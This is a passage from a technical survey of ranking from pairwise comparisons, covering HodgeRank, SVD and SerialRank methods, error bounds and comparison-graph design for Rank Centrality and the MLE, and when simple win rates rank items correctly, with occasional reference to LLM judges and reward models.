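Neither method suits small win tables, because the ratio is infinite if one item won all its comparisons with another. With nine comparisons per pair, A beats D every time with probability (8/9)^9, or about 35%, so even moderate amounts of data need a correction such as imaginary wins. Both formulas also need a ratio for every pair, so neither can be used on the three-pair test as it stands.

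### Dwork's chains and PageRank

Dwork and colleagues proposed four random walks in 2001 for merging the results of web search engines. Negahban and colleagues translate them to pairwise data, and all four look much like Rank Centrality. From item i, the walks move as follows:

- MC1 picks at random among all items that have ever beaten i.
- MC2 picks j with probability proportional to M_ji and never stays put.
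- MC3 picks one of i's opponents at random and moves there with probability M_ji.
- MC4 picks any item at random and moves there if it beat i at least half the time.

On the six-pair test, only MC3 recovers the strengths, because on a complete graph it is the same walk as Rank Centrality. MC2 scores each response i in proportion to w_i times i's losses, which gives about 2.2 : 2.0 : 1.5 : 1. MC4's walk never leaves A once it arrives, so A gets the entire score. MC1 gets worse with more data, because once every response has beaten every other at least once, it ties all four.

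MC3 also fails the three-pair test. It is Accelerated Spectral Ranking without the final division by the number of opponents, so it returns scores in the ratio 16 : 4 : 2 : 2. In Negahban and colleagues' simulations of incomplete tables, this kind of bias kept the errors of Dwork's chains from falling to zero as the number of comparisons per pair grew.

PageRank scores web pages by a random walk along the links between them. If each loser links to everyone who has beaten it, this walk is MC1 with random jumps, and it also gives every item the same score once every pair has been compared enough times. Negahban and colleagues cite a proof by Altman and Tennenholtz that PageRank is the only ranking rule that satisfies a certain set of axioms. Those axioms treat links as endorsements and don't involve any true strengths for the walk to estimate.

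### HodgeRank: least squares on the margins

A different approach is to choose scores whose differences match the observed margins. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed this into the method now known as HodgeRank. Let Y_ij = M_ij − M_ji be the margin by which i beat j. HodgeRank minimises

Σ m_ij (s_i − s_j − Y_ij)²

over all pairs that judges compared. Setting the derivative with respect to s_i to zero gives

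Σ_j m_ij (s_i − s_j) = Σ_j m_ij Y_ij.

The right side is i's wins minus its losses. In matrix form, the equations are Ls = b, where b lists these differences and L is the Laplacian of the comparison graph, with each item's number of comparisons on the diagonal and −m_ij elsewhere. If the graph is connected, this linear system has exactly one solution whose scores sum to zero, and that solution is finite even if some item never lost. This is not guaranteed for the MLE or Rank Centrality.

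Now suppose judges compared every pair equally often. Dividing by the common count leaves

n s_i − Σ_j s_j = Σ_j Y_ij,

where the sum of scores runs over all n items and is zero by convention. Therefore

s_i = (1/n) Σ_j Y_ij = (wins − losses) / n,

with wins and losses measured in win fractions, so that each opponent contributes one in total. If b_i is the item's win rate, it has (n−1) b_i wins and (n−1)(1−b_i) losses, which gives

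s_i = ((n−1)/n) × (2b_i − 1).

On a complete, balanced table, the HodgeRank score is therefore the win rate shifted and rescaled, so it contains the same information. In the running example, win rates of 0.785, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.215 become scores of 0.428, 0.15, −0.15 and −0.428.

HodgeRank differs from the win rate when some pairs have not been compared. On the chain A–B–C–D, where B and C had the same win rate, all three margins are 1/3. HodgeRank gives A, B, C and D scores of 1/2, 1/6, −1/6 and −1/2. B scores higher than C because HodgeRank takes their opponents into account.

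It is easier to see what HodgeRank assumes if we rewrite its condition as

wins of i = Σ_j m_ij × (1 + s_i − s_j) / 2.

This is the MLE's condition with a straight line in place of the logistic function. HodgeRank on margins returns the true scores if win probabilities rise linearly with the difference in score. Under the BTL model they don't rise linearly, so the fit depends on which pairs judges compared. On the three-pair test the scores are 0.39, 0.06, −0.06 and −0.39. The gap between B and C has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.11, although their strengths haven't changed.

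Using log-odds as the input fixes this. Jiang and colleagues allow several kinds of margin, including the log-odds log(M_ij / M_ji). Under the BTL model this equals θ_i − θ_j, so least squares recovers the log-strengths on any connected graph and passes both tests. On a complete, balanced table, each score is the average of the item's log-odds, which is the logarithm of the geometric mean, the rival to Saaty's method. HodgeRank on log-odds extends the geometric mean to tables with missing pairs, but it also has infinite entries when one side won every comparison.

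### The cyclic part

Whatever the input, usually no set of scores fits all the margins exactly. The leftovers R_ij = Y_ij − (s_i − s_j), weighted by m_ij, sum to zero at each item, so they describe flows that go round in loops. Jiang and colleagues measure their size with the cyclicity ratio, the weighted sum of the squared leftovers divided by the weighted sum of the squared margins. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, all scores are zero and the ratio is 1.

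The ratio measures the mismatch between the data and the model that the chosen input implies, so a nonzero ratio does not prove that the judges were inconsistent. For example, the exact BTL margins of the four responses have a ratio of 0.009, because A leads B by 1/3 and B leads C by 1/3, but A leads C by 0.6, not 2/3. With log-odds as the input, the ratio is exactly zero.

The part of the comparisons that the scores don't explain splits further into a curl part, made of loops around triangles, and a harmonic part, made of loops that appear only along longer cycles. *Least Squares Ranking on Graphs* (2010) treats the calculation as two least-squares problems, one for the scores and one for the curl. The harmonic part is always zero if judges compared every pair. If the curl is large but mostly among items with similar scores, the ranking is still reliable for items whose scores are far apart.

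Jiang and colleagues tried this on six films from Netflix's ratings data. The cyclicity ratio was 0.30 with win margins and 0.77 with average differences in star ratings. The choice of input also decided whether *Witness* or *October Sky* came second. In two triangles that contained both films, the cyclic flow per edge was about four times the gap between their scores, so the data hardly supported either order. They left out log-odds because the results were rather poor, and they saw no reason why a logarithmic scale should suit film ratings. The input that is exact under the BTL model is therefore not always the best for real data.

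By contrast, the logarithms of the exchange rates between seven currencies had no cyclic part, up to rounding. If the logarithms around any triangle of currencies had not summed to zero, traders could have made money by exchanging those currencies in a circle.

### Singular vectors of score differences

d'Aspremont, Cucuringu and Tyagi (2019), in *Ranking and synchronization from pairwise measurements via SVD*, start from a matrix H whose entry H_ij is a measurement of r_i − r_j. This could be a goal difference, the offset between two clocks, or log-odds from repeated comparisons. If every entry is present and exact, then

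H = r1ᵀ − 1rᵀ,

where 1 is the column of ones. All columns of H are combinations of r and 1, so H has rank two.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions that account for most of a matrix. For H, the two leading singular vectors span the plane that contains r and 1. The algorithm takes the direction in this plane that is perpendicular to 1, which gives the scores minus their mean, up to sign and scale. It picks the sign that contradicts fewer measurements. For the scale, it uses the median ratio of measured to estimated differences.

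With the log-odds of the four responses, the direction is 0.67, 0.22, −0.22, −0.67. Neighbouring values are 0.447 apart, while the measured differences between neighbours are 0.693, so the scale is 0.693/0.447 = 1.55. Multiplying the direction by this scale gives 1.04, 0.35, −0.35 and −1.04. These are the log-strengths after subtracting their mean, so the method passes the six-pair test.

The algorithm fails the three-pair test. It fills in missing pairs with zeros, the same value it would record for two equally strong items. From exact data on the three pairs, it obtains the direction 0.68, −0.20, 0.20, −0.68, which wrongly puts C above B, as the win rate does. d'Aspremont and colleagues give a normalised version for tables in which some items have many more comparisons than others, but it also puts C above B here.

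The theory assumes that pairs are missing at random. If each pair is present with probability p, and a measurement is correct with probability η and otherwise random noise centred on zero, the average of H is ηp times the true matrix, so the zeros weaken the signal without changing its direction. Under these assumptions, Zhong and Ling (2023), in *Improved theoretical guarantee for rank aggregation via spectral method*, prove that the error in every score is small once there are enough measurements. Four items are far too few for this averaging to work.

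The median makes the method fairly robust to outliers. In a simulation with 500 items and 30% of the measurements corrupted, the median's scale was off by 4.5%, compared with 27% for a least-squares estimate. Other methods first fill in the missing entries by searching for a rank-two matrix that fits the known ones. This avoids treating gaps as ties, but d'Aspremont and colleagues ran into computational problems when they tried it on tables with well over 1,000 items.

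### SerialRank: ordering by similarity

SerialRank rests on the idea that items of similar quality beat the same opponents and lose to the same opponents. Fogel, d'Aspremont and Vojnovic (2014), in *Spectral Ranking using Seriation*, set C_ij to 1 if i beat j, −1 if j beat i, and 0 if they tied or never met, with ones on the diagonal. The similarity of i and j is

S_ij = Σ_k (1 + C_ik C_jk) / 2,

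which counts the opponents k against whom they had the same result. A missing comparison adds a neutral 1/2.

If judges compare every pair of n items and their verdicts agree with a single ranking, two items k places apart have similarity n − k. Ranking the items is then a seriation problem, which means arranging objects in a line so that similar ones are close together. We can solve it by sorting the items by their entries in the Fiedler vector, the eigenvector for the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian of the similarity matrix S, because these entries rise or fall steadily along the true order. The vector doesn't show which end is the top, so we use the verdicts to decide.

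For the four responses, the Fiedler vector is 0.69, 0.16, −0.16, −0.69. The order is correct, but the gaps don't measure differences in strength, because the input records only which response won each comparison. Strengths of 1,000, 4, 3 and 1 would give the same four numbers. On the three-pair test, A and C tie for first and B and D tie for last, because the responses have too few opponents left to distinguish them.

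SerialRank can still rank items correctly when some verdicts are wrong. Suppose judges compare every pair once and get one verdict wrong, between items more than two places apart. The better item loses a win and ties in win count with the item just below it, while the worse item gains a win and ties with the one just above it. SerialRank still recovers the exact order because it uses the items' results against all the other opponents to separate them. Fogel and colleagues also give a version for repeated comparisons, which measures how similar items' win fractions are instead of counting matching results. Given enough data on every pair, this version finds the right order whenever the probability of winning rises with the difference in skill, so it doesn't require the BTL formula.

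SerialRank's results can look odd on real data. In *A Spectral Algorithm for Ranking using Seriation*, d'Aspremont, Fogel and Vojnovic (2014) applied several methods to the 2013–14 English Premier League season. SerialRank, Rank Centrality, the MLE and the win count all put the same four teams at the top, though not in the same order. But SerialRank moved Aston Villa from 14th in the official table to last, and Cardiff from last to 15th.

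### The assumptions side by side

The third column of the table gives the conditions under which each method is exact with unlimited data. The log-odds and ratio methods also need each side to have won at least one comparison in every pair they use.

| Method | Input | Assumed comparison model | Missing pairs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Centrality | Win fractions | BTL | Handled if the graph is connected | Strength |
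| Kendall–Wei | Wins or shares of points | None; order correct under BTL on a complete table | Distort the scores | Order |
| Keener's least-squares eigenvector | Win fractions or points | BTL | Handled if the graph is connected | Strength |
| Saaty's eigenvector | Ratios or odds | Consistent ratios, which BTL odds satisfy | Not handled | Strength |
| Geometric mean | Ratios or odds | Consistent ratios, which BTL odds satisfy | Not handled | Strength |
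| Dwork's MC3 | Win fractions | BTL | Handled only if all items have equally many opponents | Strength |
| PageRank | Links from losers to winners | None | Allowed, but they affect the scores | Order at most |
| HodgeRank on margins | Win margins | Win probability linear in the score difference | Handled if the graph is connected | Linear score; the rescaled win rate on a complete, balanced table |
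| HodgeRank on log-odds | Log-odds | BTL | Handled if the graph is connected | Log-strength |
| SVD ranking | Score differences or log-odds | Correct differences mixed with random errors; BTL for log-odds | Approximate, if missing at random | Log-strength, if the input is log-odds |
| SerialRank | Verdicts or win fractions | Win probability rises with the skill difference | Approximate, if missing at random | Order |

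## How many comparisons are needed, and between which pairs?

Rank Centrality returns the true strengths on any connected graph if the BTL model holds and the data are unlimited. When comparisons are limited, its scores contain some error, the size of which depends on how many comparisons there are and which pairs the judges compared.

### The error bound for Rank Centrality

Suppose that judges compare each pair in a connected comparison graph k times. Negahban and colleagues prove that the scores π and the true strengths w, both rescaled to sum to one, then satisfy

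‖π − w‖ / ‖w‖ ≤ C × b^(5/2) × (d_max / d_min) × (1/ξ) × √( log n / (k d_max) )

with probability at least 1 − 4n^(−C/8). The left side is the relative error, where ‖·‖ is the usual length of a vector. C is a constant of at least 8. The other symbols describe the data:

- k is the number of comparisons per pair. Quadrupling it halves the bound.
- d_max and d_min are the largest and smallest numbers of opponents that any item has. Their ratio penalises lopsided graphs.
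- b is the largest strength divided by the smallest, which is 8 in the running example. Doubling b multiplies the bound by 5.7.
- ξ is the spectral gap, which measures how well connected the graph is.

The spectral gap ξ is defined for a simpler walk than Rank Centrality's, one that ignores the results and moves from each item to a random opponent. If the eigenvalues of its transition matrix are 1 = λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … ≥ λ_n ≥ −1, then ξ = 1 − max(λ_2, −λ_n). When ξ is close to 1, the walk's position after a few steps hardly depends on where it started. A value close to 0 means that the walk either stays in one part of the graph for a long time or keeps alternating between two sets of items. On a complete graph, ξ = (n−2)/(n−1).

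The theorem applies only if k is large enough to make the right side at most 1/2. For 16 items with b = 8 and every pair compared, this takes about 1.8 million comparisons per pair, even with the smallest allowed C. Real errors are far smaller than the theorem's bound. In simulations with 400 items, about 60 opponents each, b = 10 and 32 comparisons per pair, Negahban and colleagues found that the errors of Rank Centrality and the MLE were almost indistinguishable from the Cramér–Rao bound, the theoretical minimum for unbiased estimators. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding what increases the error, but not for deciding how many comparisons to collect.

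If the pairs are chosen at random, so that each item has about d opponents, the bound becomes

‖π − w‖ / ‖w‖ ≤ 8C × b^(5/2) × √( log n / (kd) ).

The spectral gap and the degree ratio don't appear in this bound because random graphs of this kind are well connected and their nodes have fairly similar degrees. The product kd is the average number of comparisons per item. Negahban and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee an error below a constant times 1/√(kd), so Rank Centrality's error is within a factor of about √(log n) of the best possible.

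### Why random pairs cost about n log n comparisons

An item must be compared with at least one other before it can be scored. If each pair of the n items is chosen with probability d/n, an item has about d opponents on average, and the probability that it has none is about e^(−d). The expected number of items without opponents is then n e^(−d), which falls below one only when d exceeds log n. Since each pair gives two items an opponent, this takes at least about (n log n)/2 different pairs.

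If 1,000 items are compared in random pairs, with an average of three opponents per item, about 50 items are never compared. The threshold for connecting all the items is log 1,000 = 6.9 opponents per item, or about 3,450 pairs. Repeating comparisons between the same pairs doesn't help rank the items left out.

The factor log n comes from choosing pairs at random. If the pairs are chosen deliberately, 999 comparisons can connect 1,000 items, although the scores may then be very noisy.

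### Getting every score right

A small overall error can hide a large error on one item, which matters if the aim is to find the best K items. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2017), in *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking*, therefore bound the largest error of any single score. For random pairs and a fixed b, they prove that

max |π_i − w_i| / max w_i ≤ constant × √( log n / (kd) )

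with high probability, for both Rank Centrality and the MLE with a penalty on large log-strengths.

Let Δ be the gap between the K-th and (K+1)-th strengths, divided by the largest strength. If every score is off by less than half of this gap, no item from below the cut can overtake one from above it. Both methods therefore find the exact top K from a constant times

n log n / Δ²

comparisons in total. An earlier result by Chen and Suh shows that every method needs at least this order of magnitude. Halving the gap quadruples the number of comparisons.

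Proving that the errors are spread so evenly is difficult because an item's results also affect its opponents' scores. The item's Rank Centrality score depends on the noise in its own results and on a weighted average of its opponents' scores, in which the opponents' errors largely cancel. To separate these two effects, the proof recomputes the scores with that item's results replaced by their expected values. The new scores are independent of the noise in the item's results and barely differ from the original scores.

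As b grows, the number of comparisons that the proofs require grows like b² for Rank Centrality and b⁴ for the penalised MLE. This makes the spectral method look better, but Chen, Fan and colleagues leave open whether either rate is the true one.

### Where the MLE is more precise

Chen, Gao and Zhang (2020), in *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking*, work out the constant that the earlier theorem left unspecified. They prove that the MLE, without any penalty, finds the exact top K once

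kd × Δ² > 2V × ( √(log K) + √(log(n−K)) )²,

where Δ is now the gap in log-strength. Slightly below this threshold, every method fails on some sets of strengths. V measures how noisy the comparisons are. If p is the probability of winning a comparison, V is the reciprocal of the average of p(1−p) over the opponents of an item near the cut, in the worst case for the given b. It equals 4 when all strengths are the same.

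Rank Centrality's threshold has the same form, but replaces V with a constant that is larger unless b = 1. The share of misplaced items falls exponentially with the number of comparisons for both methods, but the larger constant makes it fall more slowly for Rank Centrality.

Suppose 50 of 200 items are twice as strong as the rest. The formulas then give thresholds of about 323 comparisons per item for the MLE and 329 for Rank Centrality, or roughly 32,000 and 33,000 in total. Chen, Fan and colleagues had found almost no difference between the methods when strengths took only two values, as in this example. Chen, Gao and Zhang explain that a difference can't show up in such a test. When they spread the log-strengths from 0 to 10, the MLE always did better, usually by a wide margin. That range is extreme, though, since the strongest item would lose to the weakest about once in 22,000 comparisons.

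To see how the difference grows with the range, we can use the variance formulas in Fan, Lou and colleagues (2024), *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons*. For large, well-connected tables with k comparisons per pair, the variance of item i's estimated log-strength is

- Rank Centrality: (1/k) × Σ_j w_i w_j / [ Σ_j w_i w_j / (w_i + w_j) ]²
- MLE: (1/k) × 1 / [ Σ_j w_i w_j / (w_i + w_j)² ]

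where the sums run over i's opponents. Take a large set of items, a quarter of them at each of four strengths, with every pair compared equally often. Dividing the first variance by the second gives:

| Strengths | Strongest | Second | Third | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 1.34 |
| 1,000, 100, 10, 1 | 1.05 | 2.1 | 7.6 | 33 |

To match the MLE's precision, Rank Centrality needs more comparisons by these same ratios. It is nearly as good as the MLE for strong items but can be much worse for weak ones. Because Rank Centrality weights each win by the opponent's score, one lucky win over an item of strength 1,000 can dominate the score of an item of strength 1.

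This probably also explains why the methods looked identical in Negahban and colleagues' simulations. They measured error in the strengths, not the log-strengths, so the strong items accounted for most of it. By that measure, the methods differ by only about 3% in the first row of the table. The difference on weak items is easier to see in the log-strengths, which are what a standard reward model outputs.

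Fan and colleagues prove that two spectral passes are enough to match the MLE's variance. For pairwise data, these are the first two passes of I-LSR, so with enough data its later passes do not improve precision further.

### Confidence intervals for scores and ranks

The variance formulas also give error bars, because the estimated log-strengths are approximately normally distributed in large samples. For example, if there are 100 items, 25 at each of the strengths 8, 4, 2 and 1, and every pair is compared four times, each item takes part in 396 comparisons. For an item of strength 4, the standard error of the two-pass estimate is about 0.11, so a 95% interval extends about 0.21 either way in log-strength, or a factor of about 1.24 either way in strength.

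An interval for an item's rank takes more work because the rank depends on all the scores. Fan and colleagues first build intervals for the differences between the item's score and every other item's, wide enough that all of them hold simultaneously with the chosen probability. They find this width by simulation, repeatedly multiplying each comparison's contribution to the error by a new random number. They then count the items that are clearly better and clearly worse. If 3 of 16 items are clearly better than a given item and 10 are clearly worse, the interval for its rank runs from 4 to 6.

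The same approach can test whether an item belongs in the top K, or whether two groups of judges rank an item differently. For random graphs, the theory holds with a single comparison per pair. A fixed graph requires more data, because each item's total number of comparisons must be much larger than √(n log n) times the count for the most-compared pair. This rules out designs where each item has only a few opponents.

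### When extra comparisons seem to hurt

Most of these theorems assume that every pair is equally likely to be compared, but real data are often uneven. *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries* (Lee, Makur and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a project that starts with a small set of items and adds others later, so that pairs from the original set are overrepresented. The paper models this with an adversary who can raise any pair's probability of being compared but can't lower it below a base level.

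Adding edges can shrink the spectral gap, even though it means more data. Suppose a few edges connect two clusters of items, and judges add many comparisons within one cluster. The walk then has more ways to stay inside that cluster, so it crosses to the other less often.

Lee and colleagues prove that ordinary Rank Centrality achieves the same error rate as it does for random pairs, √(log n / (kd)) for every score, if the spectral gap stays above a positive constant and no item's comparison probabilities are too uneven. Here d is the expected number of opponents at the base level.

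Their solution is to give each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and multiply the walk's transition probabilities by it. Since the weight is the same in both directions, detailed balance still holds and exact data still give the true strengths. The weights should maximize the second-smallest eigenvalue of the weighted Laplacian, called the algebraic connectivity, subject to limits on each item's total weight. A fast algorithm gets within a factor of two of the maximum without knowing which comparisons the adversary added.

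With these weights, the error bound is of order

√( log n / (kd) ) + √( n log n / (kd³) ).

The second term is harmless only if d is at least about √n. For 10,000 items, this means 100 opponents each, whereas a random graph needs only about 9 per item to be connected. Lee and colleagues suspect that the restriction comes from their proof rather than the method. In simulations with up to 135 items in three unevenly sampled blocks, reweighting reduced the error, especially for larger n. It made little difference on uniformly random graphs.

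A result from October 2026 makes reweighting unnecessary for this kind of guarantee. Yang and Ma prove that on any fixed graph, the plain MLE and count-weighted Rank Centrality have an error of order 1/√λ_D on every score, apart from factors that depend on log n and b. Here λ_D is the algebraic connectivity of the graph with each edge weighted by its number of comparisons. It is the smallest value of

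Σ m_ij (v_i − v_j)²

over all lists v of length one whose entries sum to zero. Each new comparison adds a term that cannot be negative, so λ_D never falls. The spectral gap lacks this property because its walk divides by each item's number of opponents. Fang and colleagues note the same flaw in the Cheeger constant, another measure of connectedness used in earlier bounds.

For random pairs, λ_D is of the same order as kd. The new theorem therefore gives about the same rate as uniform sampling, without requiring reweighting or √n opponents per item. It holds even if the adversary sees the first outcomes before choosing which pairs to add. Reweighting may still reduce the error on very lopsided graphs, as it did in the simulations.

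### Choosing the pairs: an example with 16 items

Someone who can choose which pairs to compare wants the most precise scores from a fixed number of comparisons. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) addresses this problem by treating the comparison graph as an electrical circuit in which every edge is a one-ohm resistor. The effective resistance R between two items is the resistance a meter would measure between them.

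The analogy works because variances combine as resistances do. Along a chain of comparisons, the variances of the estimated differences add, as resistances do in series. Two independent chains between the same two items give two estimates of their difference, and the variance of the best weighted average follows the formula for parallel resistors.

Suppose 16 items have nearly equal strengths, so every comparison is equally noisy. Rank Centrality, the MLE and least squares on log-odds then make practically the same errors in large samples. For all three, the variance of the estimated difference in log-strength between two items is 4R/k.

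In a ring of 16 items, judges compare each item only with its two neighbours, which takes 16 comparisons. At least one training recipe arranges 16 responses to a prompt this way. Two paths of eight comparisons connect opposite items. Each comparison has resistance 1, so each path has resistance 8, and the two in parallel have resistance 4.

A complete graph takes 120 comparisons and connects any two items by a direct edge and 14 two-step paths through the other items. The conductances (the reciprocals of the resistances) add up to 1 + 14 × 1/2 = 8, so the effective resistance is 1/8.

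The complete graph's variance is 32 times smaller, but it uses 7.5 times as many comparisons. For the same total number of comparisons, the ring's variance is 64/15, or about 4.3, times as large. Other designs fall in between or do worse:

| Design | Pairs compared | Largest R | Variance for equal totals (complete graph = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Ring | 16 | 4 | 4.3 |
| Star: one item against all others | 15 | 2 | 2 |
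| Four opponents each | 32 | 2/3 | 1.4 |
| Complete graph | 120 | 1/8 | 1 |

In the fourth design, the items are numbered from 0 to 15 in binary, and two items are compared if their numbers differ in exactly one digit. This design has twice as many pairs as the ring, but its largest resistance is one-sixth of the ring's. It therefore gives most of the benefit of a complete graph with about a quarter of the comparisons. With n items, the ring is about n/4 times worse than a complete graph, so with 100 items it would be about 25 times worse.

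With 240 comparisons among 16 items, judges could compare each pair in a ring 15 times or each pair in the complete graph twice. On the ring, the standard error of the difference in log-strength is 0.5 between neighbours and rises with distance to 1.03 between opposite items. In the complete graph, it is 0.5 between any two items. This fits a general result. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) shows that, up to constants, the MLE's average error on the pairs that judges compared doesn't depend on the shape of the graph, but its error on the scores does.

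The large-sample formula doesn't help if judges compare each pair in the ring only once. The MLE and uncorrected Rank Centrality then give finite log-strengths only if the wins run all the way round the ring in one direction. For equally strong items, the chance of this is 1 in 32,768, and all 16 scores would be tied. In a complete graph with one comparison per pair, the chance of finite scores is about 99.9%.

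Negahban and colleagues' bound is uninformative for a ring with an even number of items. Such a ring is bipartite, which means that its items split into two groups and every edge runs between the groups. The simple walk switches groups at every step, so λ_n = −1, ξ = 0 and the bound is infinite. Rank Centrality avoids this problem because its walk sometimes stays put. Every design in the table except the complete graph is bipartite, including the efficient one with four opponents each, so ξ = 0 is not a sign of a bad design. Yang and Ma's bound covers the ring, but it grows in proportion to n, while the actual error grows like √n.

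A comparison is more informative when the two items are closer in strength. Its information about the difference in log-strength is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the probability that the first item wins. This is 1/4 for an even match and 8/81 for A against D in the running example, so it takes about 2.5 comparisons between A and D to learn as much as from one between equals. A star therefore works well only if the central item is of middling strength.

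Sparse designs also depend heavily on the BTL formula. According to *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017), a connected graph is enough to recover the scores under models like BTL, but not if we assume only that the better item wins more often. Suppose the better item wins 75% of the time, however large the gap. In a star, every item better than the central one then beats it 75% of the time, so more comparisons on those edges can't put these items in order.

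## When is the average of pairwise wins good enough?

The win rate takes one division per item and is finite even for an item that has never lost. Whether it ranks items correctly depends mainly on whether they faced comparable opponents. On some comparison tables it gives the same order as the MLE, so a spectral score cannot improve the order under the BTL model. On others it gives a wrong order no matter how much data judges collect.

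### Unequal opponents

Take the pairs A–B, A–D and C–D from the running example again, with unlimited comparisons of each. The scores are:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True strength | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Opponents | B, D | A | D | A, C |
| Win rate | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Rank Centrality | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

B would beat C two times out of three, but the win rate ranks C higher because B was compared only with A, the strongest response, and C only with D, the weakest. If judges also compare B with C, the pairs form the ring A–B–C–D–A, and B and C both have a win rate of 0.5.

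Repeating the same comparisons makes the mistake more certain. If judges compare each of the three original pairs once, C gets the higher win rate with probability 4/9, B gets it with probability 1/9, and otherwise they tie. With nine comparisons per pair, C comes out ahead 89% of the time and B only 4%. In general, as the comparisons accumulate, the win rate of item i settles on

(1/d_i) Σ_j σ(θ_i − θ_j),

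where the sum runs over i's d_i opponents. This depends on who the opponents were, and repeats do nothing to change that.

A table without gaps can have the same problem if some pairs have many more comparisons than others. For example, if judges compare all six pairs, but compare A–B and C–D more than 2.8 times as often as the other four, C again passes B. Averaging an item's row of M, instead of dividing its total wins by its total comparisons, removes this bias because each opponent then counts equally. But a pair with very few comparisons then gets as much weight as a pair with many, which adds noise.

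### How large the error gets

Negahban and colleagues also tested the win rate in their simulations of 400 items, each compared with about 60 random opponents. They spaced the strengths evenly on a logarithmic scale, with the strongest about ten times the weakest, and scored each method by the pairs it put in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs whose strengths were far apart. As the number of comparisons per pair, k, grew, the errors of Rank Centrality and the MLE were similar and fell in proportion to 1/√k, while the win rate's error levelled off above zero.

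A short calculation explains the floor. If an item meets d random opponents k times each, the variance of its win rate is approximately

(1/d) × [ variance of p + (average of p(1−p)) / k ],

where p is the item's probability of beating an opponent, which varies from one opponent to the next. The first term comes from the luck of the draw, since some items get harder opponents than others. The second comes from chance in the individual verdicts. Only the second shrinks as k grows.

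For an item in the middle of the simulated range, the variance of p is 0.024 and the average of p(1−p) is 0.226. The table below converts the resulting standard errors into places in the true order of 400 items, and compares them with the MLE's, using the large-sample variance formula for log-strengths:

| Comparisons per pair | Win rate: typical error in places | MLE: typical error in places |
|---|---|---|
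| 1 | 50 | 47 |
| 9 | 22 | 16 |
| 32 | 18 | 8 |
| Unlimited | 16 | 0 |

With one comparison per pair, the win rate and the MLE are almost equally good, because chance in the verdicts adds much more error than the differences between opponents. At about nine comparisons per pair, the two sources of error are the same size. Beyond that, more repeats help the MLE much more than the win rate. More opponents help both methods, because the whole variance is divided by the number of opponents, d.

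Evidence from language-model judges fits the first row. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) used SummEval, which has 16 machine-written summaries of each article, so comparing every pair in both orders takes 240 comparisons per article. With a random 48 of these, an average of six per summary, fitting the BTL model to the verdicts gave only mild gains over the win rate. Averaging the judge's stated probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the rank correlation with human scores by 3 to 4 points out of 100. With all 240 comparisons, that advantage shrank to less than one point.

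Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, left the win rate out of their experiments because earlier work had found it inferior on many tasks. That seems reasonable for their purpose, ranking texts from as few comparisons as possible, but it would be a poor reason to drop the win rate when a judge compares every pair. They also found that the choice among several probabilistic models had little effect on the final rankings.

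Negahban and colleagues also tested the methods on a Washington Post poll from the winter of 2010–11 that asked readers which of two political figures or groups had had the worse year. The poll covered every pair of 67 entities. For each method, they computed a ranking from all the data, deleted pairs at random, and measured how far entities moved on average when they ranked them again. Entities moved less under Rank Centrality, the MLE and Dwork's MC2 than under the win rate, MC1, MC3 and MC4.

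This test measures stability, not accuracy. It compared each method only with itself, so a method that ignored the data would have scored perfectly. MC2 did well here, although it fails to recover the true strengths even from a complete BTL table. The poll suggests that the win rate is sensitive to missing pairs in real data, but the simulation is better evidence that this sensitivity leads to wrong rankings.

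### Making win rates comparable

Hamilton and colleagues describe one remedy, due to Firth, that keeps the win rate's scale but corrects for which opponents an item faced. It divides the item's wins by its "effective" number of comparisons, where a comparison with a weak opponent counts as more than one and a comparison with a strong opponent as less. Each comparison's weight is the item's probability of winning it divided by the item's average probability of winning against everyone.

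On the three pairs, C beats D with probability 2/3, but it would win only 0.4 of its comparisons if it faced all three others. Each comparison with D therefore counts as 0.667/0.4 = 1.67 comparisons, and C's corrected win rate is 0.667/1.67 = 0.4. Each of B's comparisons with A counts as 0.333/0.6 = 0.56, so B's corrected rate is 0.6 and the order is right again.

The weights depend on the win probabilities, which we don't know in advance. Hamilton and colleagues show that if each item's corrected rate must equal its average win probability, then its actual wins must equal its expected wins. This is the MLE's condition, so under the BTL model the correction means fitting the MLE and then computing how often each item would win if it met all the others equally often.

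*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* recommends this kind of average, which it calls the Round-Robin Winning Percentage. It is defined even when some estimated probabilities are 0 or 1. The paper suggests using it for mid-season league tables when the teams will eventually play a balanced schedule.

If the comparisons haven't been chosen yet, a simpler solution is to give every item the same opponents. For example, judges could compare each new response with the same ten reference responses and never with another new one. Under the BTL model, a response's expected win rate against the same opponents rises with θ_i, so sorting by expected win rate puts the new responses in the right order, even though most pairs are never compared.

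The choice of reference responses still affects the numbers. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) proves that any evaluation of a response generator is a form of win rate against a chosen set of opponents if it respects both the judges' preferences and the frequency of each response. Under the BTL model, the same generator comes out best whichever opponents one chooses. Without the BTL assumption, a different set of opponents can produce a different winner.

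The theorem also allows us to transform each win probability before averaging. Under the BTL model, the average of i's log-odds is θ_i minus the average θ of its opponents, which preserves the gaps between log-strengths. A plain average of probabilities compresses the gaps at both ends of the scale.

### Complete, balanced tables

If judges compare every pair equally often, no item gains an advantage by facing weak opponents more often than other items do. Under the BTL model, the win rates then contain all the information in the data about the items' strengths.

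To see this, let W_i be the number of comparisons that item i won. Collecting the terms of the log-likelihood gives

ℓ(θ) = Σ_i W_i θ_i − Σ m_ij log( e^θ_i + e^θ_j ),

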